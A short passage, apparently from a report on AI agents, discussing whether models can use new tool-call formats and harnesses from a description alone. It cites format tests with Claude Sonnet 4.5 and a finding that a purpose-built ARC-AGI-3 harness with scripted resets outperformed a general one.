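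Finally, strong models may learn to use any format given only its description, which would make varied training unnecessary. In the Qwen Team's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well with XML and JSON calls on Terminal-Bench, but in one coding harness it often got the syntax wrong even though the prompt specified it. Models that can use every format may also have gained that ability from varied training.

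Rodionov found that describing a harness's rules may not be enough, even for recent models. A harness built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 outperformed the general one, including with GPT-5.6-sol, although it supplied no extra rules or solutions. The general agent's description already explained when to reset a failed game, but having a script handle the resets recovered about 34% to 60% of the gap. A model that can read a new harness's rules may therefore still perform worse there than in a harness that enforces them.
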